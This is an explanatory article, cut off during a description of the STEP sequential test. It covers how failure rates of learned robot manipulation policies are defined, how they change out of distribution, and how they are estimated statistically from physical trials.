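# Out-of-Distribution Failure Rates of Robots: Measurement and Acceptable Risk

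## Robot policies and what counts as a failure

A robot's failure rate is the probability that an attempt at a task goes wrong. Robots that learn their movements from data fail more often out of distribution (OOD), when objects, rooms or instructions differ from those in the data. Their makers now want to deploy them in warehouses and homes, where many of these things will differ. How often the robots fail there, and how much failure people should accept, depends first on what counts as a failure.

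A robot arm given the typed instruction "put the mug on the shelf" needs a program that repeatedly turns camera images and the instruction into movements until the mug is in place. Roboticists call this program a policy. Many policies come from imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements, and training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, hundreds to thousands of such demonstrations can teach a complex skill. Each Toyota policy predicts the next 16 small steps of movement, the arm carries out the first eight, and the policy then predicts again from new images.

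A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a large model already trained on pictures and text, so it can connect words like "mug" and "shelf" to images before it trains on any robot data. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes that robot data as camera images and action sequences paired with a written instruction. Some VLAs do everything in one network. Others, as *VLAMotor* (2026) describes them, have a planning part that breaks the instruction into basic actions and a second part that carries them out. Researchers often test OpenVLA, whose code and weights are public, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

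Researchers test a policy in trials, also called rollouts or episodes. Each trial is one attempt that starts from a set condition and ends in success, failure or timeout. With *k* successes in *n* trials, the measured success rate is *k*/*n* and the measured failure rate is 1 − *k*/*n*. Both rates depend on the task as well as the policy. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) ran OpenVLA in simulation from 50 fixed starting states per task, and it succeeded in 80% of trials at putting a book in a desk caddy but only 12% at putting two moka pots on a stove. The Toyota team say they could have raised or lowered their absolute rates by making the tasks easier or harder. They aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because those best distinguish good policies from bad ones. A published failure rate therefore depends partly on the experimenters' choice of tasks, and a high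 one doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is bad at everything.

### One trial, several scores

Suppose the arm reaches the mug but closes its gripper on air at 12 seconds. A second grasp holds at 25 seconds. The arm lifts the mug at 28 seconds, stands it upright on the shelf at 48 and withdraws at 55. The task has five milestones: reach, grasp, lift, place and withdraw.

| Scoring rule | Score for this trial |
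|---|---|
| Strict success, first grasp only | Failure |
| Partial credit, first grasp only | 1 of 5 milestones |
| Strict success, retries allowed, no time limit | Success |
| Strict success, retries allowed, 30-second limit | Failure |
| Partial credit, retries allowed, 30-second limit | 3 of 5 milestones |

The robot did the same thing in every row. Published tests use all these kinds of rules. *GeoMem-VLA* (2026) requires the robot to finish the whole procedure without help and counts partial completion as a failure. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports both a success rate, which counts trials that finish every step within three minutes, and a progress score, which gives 0.67 for completing four steps out of six.

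Partial credit can show a developer which part of a task needs work. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues had two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the whole task in only 4 (17%), because it had trouble picking the pancake up afterwards. The strict success rate, which counts only complete runs, matters more to a user, who would not be served a pancake in the other 19. Strict rates also fall quickly as tasks get longer. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time once the robot has reached it, the robot completes the whole task 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

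Retries, by contrast, raise the measured success rate. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt. If a grasp succeeds 70% of the time and the tries are independent, a single retry raises success to 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Real tries are probably less independent, since whatever made the gripper miss the mug the first time may well make it miss again. A retry is also possible only if the first failure doesn't break the mug.

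When a trial ends also affects the measured success rate. The Toyota team found that their policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, the opposite of what they expected. Simulated trials stopped at a fixed time limit, while an operator decided when to stop the real ones. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the real success rate was similarly low.

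Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, a test of four policies moving objects between bins, builds the clock into the definition. Let *T* be the time the robot needs for one operation, with *T* infinite if it can no longer recover, for instance because the object has fallen outside the workspace. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability that *T* is at most *t*. The failure rate under a time limit τ is then 1 − *F*(τ). It shrinks as the limit grows, down to a floor made up of the operations that never finish. At 30 seconds the three best policies had success rates of 44 to 51%. Which of them was best depended on the score: GR00T, from Nvidia, led at the 30-second mark, π0.5 led on throughput relative to a person, and a smaller policy, ACT, was the likeliest to beat the person's time on a given object. (The gap between GR00T and π0.5 was too small for any of his tests to resolve.)

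Even a strict rule with a fixed time limit leaves borderline cases. Three of the researchers behind the pancake experiment once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over. Two of them scored a failure and the third a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose writing the criterion down beforehand, in enough detail to cover the cup as well as the ice. A computer can apply such a rule consistently, but the rule still needs a threshold. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, re-examined a simulated task in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. The benchmark requires each mug to stand within 30 mm of the centre of its plate, and π0.5 passed in 45 of 50 trials. All five failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, and in each one both mugs were resting on their plates. If these trials were scored by the instruction instead, the failure rate would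 drop from 10% to zero.

The same task can also make a policy look more reliable than it is. The benchmark ends a trial as soon as the goal is met, and a variant of OpenVLA passed 47 of 50 trials. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let the policy run for one more second. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of the 47 trials; in one of the others, the gripper had never let go of the mug and lifted it off again. Requiring the mugs to stay in place for that second would raise the failure rate from 6% to 68%. That rule is probably too strict, since some of those robots may have been about to settle, but it shows how much one clause of the criterion can change the failure rate.

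Human scorers also add some noise. When the Toyota team had other people re-check about a quarter of its real-world trials, the success label differed in 2.31% of cases. This disagreement hardly matters for a policy that fails half the time, but it would be as large as the failure rate of a policy that fails 2% of the time.

### Task failure, intervention, breakdown and harm

All the failures discussed so far are task failures, meaning the trial did not meet its criterion, whether or not anything was damaged. Many task failures are uneventful. In one simulated Toyota task, which was to turn a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

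An intervention is a person stopping, correcting or taking over the robot. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks warehouse items, calls for a human in the rare cases where it cannot handle an item. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition, since the item reaches its place but only with human help. Gao and colleagues therefore want records to distinguish between tasks a robot completed unaided, after a retry and with help. By itself, a low intervention count can mean either that the robot rarely needed help or that its supervisor stepped in too late.

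A robot's hardware can break down however good its policy is. Agility Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, had a few robots in the field with a leg that failed whenever they crouched. The company's technology chief told Understanding AI (2026) that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over time until crouching disconnected a cable, which standing up pushed back in. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a test of fifty short trials on a new robot would very likely have missed it.

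A harmful failure injures someone or damages property. People usually worry about humanoids falling, because most legged robots must balance actively and collapse if their motors stop. Trying not to fall is also dangerous. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a robot must throw a leg forward very fast and hard to catch itself, and that this burst of energy is the unsafe part.

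Harm and task failure only partly overlap. In the pancake experiment, the policy that failed 19 times in 23 never collided with anything, while another failed only 6 times in 17 but collided twice. These counts are small, but the pattern recurs in larger tests. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, each policy fine-tuned for the benchmark's tasks broke a safety rule in 6 to 21% of its successful trials. *MANIGUARD* also found that some policies looked safe largely because they never touched the objects. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), GR00T frequently caused damage in simulated household tasks, even in those it usually completed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that a physical arm also completed tasks unsafely.

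We should interpret these numbers carefully, though, because a robot can break a safety rule without injuring anyone. In a simulated task of turning on a stove and placing a pot on it, Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied a contact-force limit of 140 newtons, taken from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. In 47 of π0.5's 50 successful runs, the robot exceeded this limit, each time while pressing the stove's button. That much force might damage the button or injure a hand in its place, but no people were present in these runs.

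The probability of harm in a trial has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | task failure) × P(task failure) + P(harm | task success) × P(task success)

In a hypothetical case, a robot fails 10% of its trials, and someone is hurt in one of every 1,000 failures and one of every 100,000 successes. The probability of injury per trial is then 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001, or about one in 9,000, far below the 10% task failure rate. The gap between the two rates depends on how often failures and successes each lead to injury, which a success rate does not measure and which varies by task. Dropping a sponge and dropping a kettle of boiling water each count as one task failure, but the kettle is much more likely to hurt someone.

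### Attempts, hours, demands and miles

Robot papers mostly count failures per attempt. Operating hours are a better unit for breakdowns and interventions, since a motor wears out or overheats with use, regardless of how that use is divided into tasks. For safety functions, the parts of a machine meant to prevent harm, engineers often count failures per demand. A protective stop that should halt the arm when someone steps close is idle most of the day, so its failure rate is the share of those approaches in which it fails to halt the arm. For vehicles, the usual unit is the mile.

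Converting a failure rate from one of these units to another requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of attempts, hours or miles over which failures could occur. A robot that fails one in ten attempts to shelve a mug fails about once every ten hours if it makes one attempt an hour, and about once every ten minutes if it makes one a minute.

Units can get mixed up even within a single test. In Arkhangelskiy's experiment, the operator made a safety stop in between 2.0% and 18.6% of episodes, depending on the policy. But each episode contained many separate placements, so these are not rates per object. He also computes a mean time between failures or assists by dividing the average time spent on an operation, capped at the time limit, by the share of operations that did not finish within that limit. By this formula, a slower robot with the same failure rate per attempt gets a longer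 time between failures and looks more reliable, because it makes fewer attempts per hour.

### Demonstration videos

Most people see these robots in videos, and a video of a success doesn't show how many attempts were made. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that viewers may be watching the one success in 100 attempts. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The makers can also keep anything the robot isn't ready for out of the scene, and edit the footage. Rivière and Denain describe most robot demonstrations as short, heavily edited clips. In one, of a robot putting earphones into their case, the changing playback speed made it hard for them to tell how slow the robot was.

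Some robot demonstrations don't involve a policy. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Elon Musk told the guests that this was "not a canned video". The demonstration was live, but human operators were apparently controlling the robots remotely, according to Understanding AI. We can learn about the hardware from such a demonstration, but almost nothing about how often a policy would fail at the same task.

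Some companies publish more informative evidence. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten tasks from Holson's list of everyday challenges and reported that its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. The robot maker Figure released an uncut hour of video of a humanoid sorting packages, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. This is much better evidence than a clip because the failures stay in, but it covers only one set-up and the kinds of package that happened to be on the belt. According to Import AI (2026), the company behind the home robot Memo claims a 99.1% success rate at folding clothes, with 778 successful folds, which implies about seven failures in 785 attempts. The company says part of the remaining gap to reliable deployment comes from failures that appear only after the policy has run repeatedly in the real world.

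## What out-of-distribution means for a robot

Suppose the mug-shelving arm fails on 2% of white mugs standing on a counter, 20% of glass mugs and 60% of mugs hanging from hooks. In an office where every mug is white and stands on a counter, it fails in 2% of attempts. With the same policy in a café where 70% of the mugs are white ones on a counter, 20% are glass and 10% hang from hooks, it fails in 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 11.4% of attempts.

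Write *x* for the conditions of a trial, meaning everything outside the policy that can affect the outcome, such as the objects, their positions, the light and the wording of the instruction. Let failure(*x*) be the probability that a trial under those conditions fails, and let *Q* be a distribution over conditions, which gives the frequency of each. The failure rate is then an average:

p(*Q*) = E[failure(*x*)], for *x* drawn from *Q*

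The office and the café have different *Q*s, so the same policy has a different failure rate in each. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of average. In its grasping example, an attempt scores 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't, so the average score over a distribution of environments is a failure rate. The *Q* that matters to a user is the deployment distribution, the mix of conditions the robot meets in use.

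A condition is out of distribution for a robot if the training data covered it too thinly or not at all. This definition leaves open how much coverage is enough. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field has no generally agreed, precise definition.

### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar attempts

If we sort a robot's attempts into familiar and unfamiliar ones, its failure rate is a weighted average of two numbers:

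p = (1 − *w*) p_in + *w* p_out

Here *w* is the share of attempts made under unfamiliar conditions, p_in is the failure rate in familiar conditions, and p_out is the failure rate in unfamiliar ones. If a robot has p_in = 2% and p_out = 40%, and 10% of its attempts are unfamiliar, it fails in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% of all attempts. If 30% are unfamiliar, it fails in 13.4%. To keep the total below 5%, its owner must keep *w* below about 8%.

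Most of these failures come from unfamiliar attempts, even when such attempts are uncommon. At *w* = 10%, they contribute 4 of the 5.8 percentage points. Halving the failure rate in familiar conditions would lower the total only to 4.9%, while halving the rate in unfamiliar conditions would lower it to 3.8%.

The same average can also come from very different distributions of failures across homes. If a tenth of the attempts in every home are unfamiliar, every owner sees a failure rate of about 5.8%. If nine homes in ten are entirely familiar and the tenth is entirely unfamiliar, the average is still 5.8%, but nine owners see 2% and one sees 40%. The second pattern is probably more realistic for conditions that persist in a home, like a dark kitchen or a cramped cupboard. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar clustering over time: engineers train a vehicle's vision on shuffled images from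 many trips and kinds of weather, but the vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on any one trip.

*Q* can shift even when every task and condition was in the training data. Sinha and colleagues imagine a robot that engineers train on ten household tasks for the best average performance. Training might sacrifice floor-sweeping for gains on other tasks, but some owners mostly want their floors swept. Suppose the robot fails 40% of the time at sweeping and 2% of the time at each of the other nine tasks. Engineers who test all ten equally often measure a 5.8% failure rate, while an owner who asks for sweeping half the time sees a 21% failure rate.

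### What can change

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by how they affect a policy's inputs and the movements it has to produce. A change is visual if it alters the camera images at the start of the task, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be any combination of these, and the taxonomy divides the combinations into 22 finer kinds. The table applies the scheme to a robot that has learned to put a carrot on a plate.

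| What changes | Example | First images | Instruction | Correct movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A tablecloth in another colour | Change | Same | Same |
| Layout | The carrot starts somewhere else | Change | Same | Changes |
| Object | A zucchini replaces the carrot | Change | Changes | Changes |
| Instruction, same goal | "Put the orange object on the plate" | Same | Changes | Same |
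| Instruction, new goal | "Put the carrot in the sink" | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Physics | The carrot looks the same but is more slippery | Same | Same | Changes |
| Robot body | The arm has a new gripper | Change | Same | Changes |

The unfamiliar conditions in the physics row are hard to spot in advance. At the start of the trial, the images and the instruction are identical to those for an ordinary carrot, and the difference appears only once the gripper closes.

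Gao, Belkhale and colleagues measure each change from a chosen base task rather than from the training data. They point out that it is hard to say what would count as new for a policy trained on a very large and varied set of recordings. They mostly consider one change at a time, whereas a new kitchen changes the objects, layout, lighting and worktop at once.

The timing of a change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness test built on the simulated tabletop benchmark LIBERO, separates static shifts from runtime interventions. Experimenters set a static shift before the robot starts and hold it fixed, for example by putting the plate in a new place. A runtime intervention happens during the trial, for example when the plate slides away while the arm is carrying the carrot towards it. The benchmark has 22 kinds of static shift and 20 kinds of runtime intervention, some of which form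 matched pairs.

A policy's success under a static change, which is present from the start of a trial, is a poor guide to its success under the same kind of change at runtime, partway through the trial. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the receiving object had a new pose from the start, but in only 29.2% when the pose changed partway through. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3% of trials when the change was static and 60.8% when it came at runtime. One possible reason, which the benchmark did not test, is that a camera change at the start affects every image in the trial, while a later one leaves the early images intact.

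### How small errors create unfamiliar states

A robot can start a trial in familiar conditions and still end up in unfamiliar ones. For example, its gripper might close a centimetre too far to the left and tip a mug. If the demonstrator never tipped the mug, the training data contain no example of what to do with a tilted one. The robot's next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and may tip the mug further.

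Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the inputs in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that imitation learning breaks this assumption, because a policy's own movements influence what its cameras record next. Suppose a policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits. Each step costs at most 1, and the task lasts *T* steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting bound as

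J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + *T*²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) the demonstrator's. The square comes from multiplying two factors of *T*. The policy has *T* opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the task's length.

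If ε = 0.1% and a task has 100 steps, a policy that recovers from each mistake immediately makes 0.1 wrong steps per trial on average, while one that never recovers makes about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure to 0.2 and nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

The failure rate on a pass-or-fail score grows more slowly than this. If one mistake fails the trial, the failure rate in this example is the chance of at least one mistake, which is about 9.5% for 100 steps and 18% for 200. The theorem implies that the robot can spend much more of a long trial off course, but not that doubling a task's length quadruples the share of failed trials. Time off course matters most when every wrong step can knock something over.

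Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the performance gap between imitator and demonstrator need not grow quadratically with the length of the task. It grows only linearly if training penalises the policy according to the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the demonstrator's action, the demonstrator is deterministic, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Their main analysis assumes that the family of policies includes one that matches the demonstrator exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the demonstrator once they had adjusted the rewards for length.

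Robot arms are a less favourable case, according to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A policy can match a chess move exactly, but it can only approximate a joint angle, so guarantees that rely on exact matches don't carry over. They prove that for some systems, even ones where disturbances die out by themselves, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two physical systems it has, and any policy that imitates the demonstrator well must destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because its errors were large at first but did not accumulate.

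This worst-case result shows that such systems exist, but not that shelving a mug is one of them. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous movements, and its performance did not get worse with length. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways around their result. One is to carry out several predicted movements before looking at new images, as the Toyota policies do with their eight steps. Another is to collect demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies these two remedies further, on the grounds that a different learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential growth.

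Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which collects the missing examples directly. The policy runs, an expert demonstrator labels the states it reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the policy's extra errors grow only linearly with the length of the task. However, the demonstrator has to keep labeling states, including ones that nobody would have thought to demonstrate.

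### Shortcuts in the training data

A policy can also reproduce its demonstrations well by relying on the wrong cue. In many robot datasets, each scene appears with only one task. If a cabinet appears only in demonstrations of opening it, for example, a policy can fit the data by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this shortcut goes by training a policy on images alone, without the instructions.

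The vision-only policy did surprisingly well without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks that closely resembled the training data, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, against 47.8% for a policy with instructions. It also scored between 86% and 99.6% on three parts of LIBERO in which each scene has only one task. In the fourth part, the same scene is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The vision-only policy scored 9.8% on that part, while the policy with instructions scored 97.4%.

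Lian and colleagues then trained on two large and varied robot datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The vision-only policy's error in predicting the recorded movements was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy that also received instructions. They call these errors comparable, although the first is about 60% larger. The vision-only policy's success rate was near 0% in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training scenes. A policy can therefore predict recorded movements fairly well and still fail almost every trial in scenes that look different from its training data.

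The vision-only policy had to act on unfamiliar images without instructions. The simulator's unfamiliar look cannot fully explain its collapse, since a baseline policy that received instructions succeeded there in 55.2% of trials.

Information theory explains why more data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. Let *v* be the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. Then

I(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*)

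The left side measures the information shared by the instruction and the action once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If each scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the left side is also zero, and the policy can match the demonstrations without using the instruction. Demonstrating several tasks in the same scene makes the right side positive.

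Hiding the instructions shows that the shortcut is available, but not that ordinary VLAs take it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides some more direct evidence. High-scoring policies kept making the original grasping movement after the experimenters removed the object, and moved almost identically when meaningless text replaced the instruction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations do not by themselves prove memorisation. They do suggest that a high score on familiar tasks can hide a dependence on details that will differ in another room.

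### Hard cases for the definition

No two trials place a familiar mug in exactly the same spot, so strictly speaking every position is new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, note the same difficulty with image classifiers, where only the training images themselves are certainly in distribution. They show a classifier whose accuracy drops from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as the test images get brighter, and nothing in that sequence marks the point where the images become OOD. Most people would say that a mug two centimetres from several demonstrated positions is covered by the demonstrations and that one at the unused end of the counter isn't. Anyone who reports an OOD failure rate has to draw a line between these cases and say where it is.

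Now suppose glass mugs are rare in training but not absent, appearing in two of every thousand demonstrations, and are equally rare in the café. The training and deployment distributions match, so there is no shift, yet the policy may fail on nearly every glass mug because it learned too little from so few examples. Sinha and colleagues therefore distinguish a distribution shift, which is a difference between two distributions, from the limits of a particular model's competence. A definition that includes thin coverage counts the glass mug as OOD. This seems right for a report on failures, but it makes the boundary depend partly on the policy, because one that builds on millions of pictures of glassware might need fewer demonstrations.

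The last case is a change in the separate metadata file that converts a VLA's outputs, usually scaled numbers, into physical movements. The conditions and the trained weights stay the same. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) analyses a scheme in which the file gives a low value *q*₀₁ and a high value *q*₉₉ for each direction of movement, taken from the range of movements in a particular dataset. An output *z* becomes the movement *q*₀₁ + *z*(*q*₉₉ − *q*₀₁). If the range runs from −2 to 2 centimetres, an output of 0.75 moves the arm 1 centimetre. With a file from another dataset, whose range runs from −4 to 8 centimetres, the same output moves it 5 centimetres.

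Tai replayed recorded demonstrations from LIBERO with the metadata of a related dataset. The starting conditions were entirely familiar, but successes dropped from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28 on one set of tasks, and from 26 out of 26 to none on another. When he gradually changed the metadata from the correct values to the wrong ones, successes on the first set went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and 2. The experiment does not give a failure rate for a working robot, because it replayed fixed recordings in simulation, with no policy using new images to correct the robot's actions.

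The fault lies in how the system converts outputs into movements, so it would be misleading to call this an OOD failure. Tai argues that the metadata are part of the policy that the robot executes. On that view, p(*Q*) is a property of the whole system of weights, scaling and controller, and a test with one metadata file is weak evidence of how the same weights would perform with another. On a working robot the two problems could also combine, because wrongly scaled movements would soon take the arm into states that no demonstration covers.

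### Unfamiliar does not mean failed

Whether a condition is familiar to a robot depends on the training data, not on whether the robot succeeds. A robot may shelve a purple mug correctly although every demonstration used a white one, and may drop a white mug in a position it has practised hundreds of times. Guérin and colleagues point out both mismatches in image classifiers, which can label a distorted image correctly and an ordinary one wrongly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that popular detection methods measure a model's uncertainty or an input's distance from the training data, neither of which is the same as being out-of-distribution.

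One response is to define OOD in terms of failure. Farid and colleagues count a new distribution of environments as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than on the training distribution. If colour makes no difference to a drone's policy, a differently coloured building is not OOD for that drone. This definition suits an alarm, which should not go off for harmless changes.

This definition is circular for measuring failure rates, though. If only conditions that raise the failure rate count as OOD, then robots fail more often out of distribution by definition. A definition based on what the training data cover lets experimenters test whether they do. They could find that one unfamiliar condition barely affects the failure rate and that another raises it sharply.

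### When the deployment distribution is unknown

Once someone has specified *Q*, p(*Q*) is a definite number, even if nobody has measured it. The phrase "OOD failure rate" does not specify a *Q*, because it leaves out how often each condition outside the training data occurs. Purple mugs, wet floors and a missing camera are all outside the training data of many robots, and a robot's failure rate across them depends on whether it meets mostly purple mugs or mostly missing cameras.

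Benchmark designers choose how often each kind of shift occurs, often by giving each test equal weight. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for instance, π0.5 failed in 6.7% of trials with reworded instructions and 56.7% with altered camera views or images, while its average over all the static shifts was 33.3%. That average is useful for comparing policies on the same test, but it may not match the failure rate in a warehouse with fixed cameras and varied instructions.

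Separate rates for each condition are more useful, because users can weight them by their own mix. Users who don't know their mix can still conclude that their overall rate lies between the lowest and highest rates. With 2% for familiar attempts and 40% for unfamiliar ones, the total can't be above 40%, whatever *w* is. This only holds if the measured conditions include everything the robot will meet. The robot could fail at any rate on a cracked mug that nobody tested, and the 40% may itself be an average over easier and harder conditions.

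The other approach is to narrow *Q* by limiting the conditions in which the robot may work. Engineers call these conditions an operational design domain. A maker might allow the robot to handle only mugs from a list, on a dry counter, above a certain level of light. This reduces *w* if people keep to the limits, and it gives testers a definite set of conditions to sample from. Sinha and colleagues regard provable safety guarantees as virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions of this kind, because engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned parts. For the same reason, a list of permitted conditions may leave out one that affects whether the robot fails.

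The restriction also reduces the share of requests the robot completes, which the failure rate doesn't measure. The robot in the earlier example fails in 2% of familiar attempts and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 30% of its requests are unfamiliar. If it turns down every unfamiliar request, its failure rate drops from 13.4% to 2%, but it completes only 0.7 × 98% = 68.6% of what its owner asks for, compared with 86.6% before. This may be worthwhile if failures break things, but not if they only waste a minute. For the restriction to work this well, the robot or its owner must also be able to reliably recognise an unfamiliar request.

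Operating conditions also change after the test, as when a café buys new mugs or a warehouse moves its shelves. A robot's failure rate measured in March may therefore be different by September, even in the same building. Ando (2026), in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, proposes replacing the fixed operating domain with a "dynamic site envelope" and separating evidence that a robot is capable from evidence that it is ready for a particular place. Evidence of readiness would have to remain valid after the site or the model changes.

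## Estimating a failure rate from physical trials

Suppose the café owner hands the mug-shelving arm 20 randomly chosen mugs and it fails twice. The measured failure rate is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different, because the number of failures varies by chance from one set of 20 attempts to the next.

The standard description of this variation is the binomial model, which assumes that every trial has the same probability *p* of failing and that no trial affects any other. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* trials is then

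P(*k* failures) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials fail. Some mugs are harder to shelve than others, but the model still holds if the owner picks each mug at random, because every trial then has the same chance of failing before the pick.

A robot with a true failure rate of 10% fails exactly twice in only 29% of 20-trial tests. It has no failures in 12% of them and four or more in 13%. Two tests of the same unchanged robot could therefore show failure rates of 0% and 20%.

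### The Clopper-Pearson interval

A confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates compatible with an observed number of failures. Clopper and Pearson published the most common one in 1934. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a robot would have only a 2.5% chance of failing as few times as it did, and its lower end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of failing as many times as it did. For 2 failures in 20 trials, the interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the experiment.

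| Failures | Trials | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 20 | 200 | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% |

The measured rate is 10% in every row. 100 trials are not enough to show that the true rate is between 5% and 15%. About 200 trials are enough, but only if the measured rate is near the middle of that range. Halving the interval takes roughly four times as many trials.

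Most robot experiments are much smaller than this. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark on real robots, runs each task 10 times, and *TF²-Steering* (2026), which tests a way of using touch to correct a robot's movements, runs 20 trials per method on each task. Even if all 10 trials of a task succeed, the interval still includes failure rates of up to 31%.

### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. This takes more trials than measuring a single policy, because both measured rates vary by chance. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, and a developer runs each 20 times, the worse policy will have more successes in about one experiment in five.

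To plan a comparison, the developer chooses two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of finding a difference of a given size when it does exist. With these usual values, true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average *m*, the number of trials needed for each policy is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

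For 60% and 70%, this gives 356 trials for each policy, or 712 in total. With 50 trials each, the power is about 18%, so the developer would usually miss the improvement. Telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 435 trials each. Large differences take far fewer trials to detect, about 23 each for 56% against 92%.

Toyota's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials. In a small experiment, a modest real improvement reaches statistical significance only when chance makes it look larger, so published improvements will tend to be overestimates.

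### Stopping a comparison early

A developer who plans for 356 trials per policy will waste most of them if the policies' failure rates turn out to differ by 40 points. Checking the results after every trial and stopping once they are significant can save trials, but each check adds another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of about 19%.

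Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that allows a check after every trial. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter fixes the significance level, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy, say 50.
2. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 steps. The total risk of a false positive can be at most 0.1% after one step, 1% after ten and 5% after all 50.
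3. Before the experiment, a computer works out which pairs of success counts are lopsided enough at each step to justify stopping. It checks the risk for policies that are equally good, which is the hardest case.
4. The experimenter runs each policy once, updates the two counts, and looks up whether to stop or continue. If the counts never justify stopping, the experimenter draws no conclusion about which policy is better.

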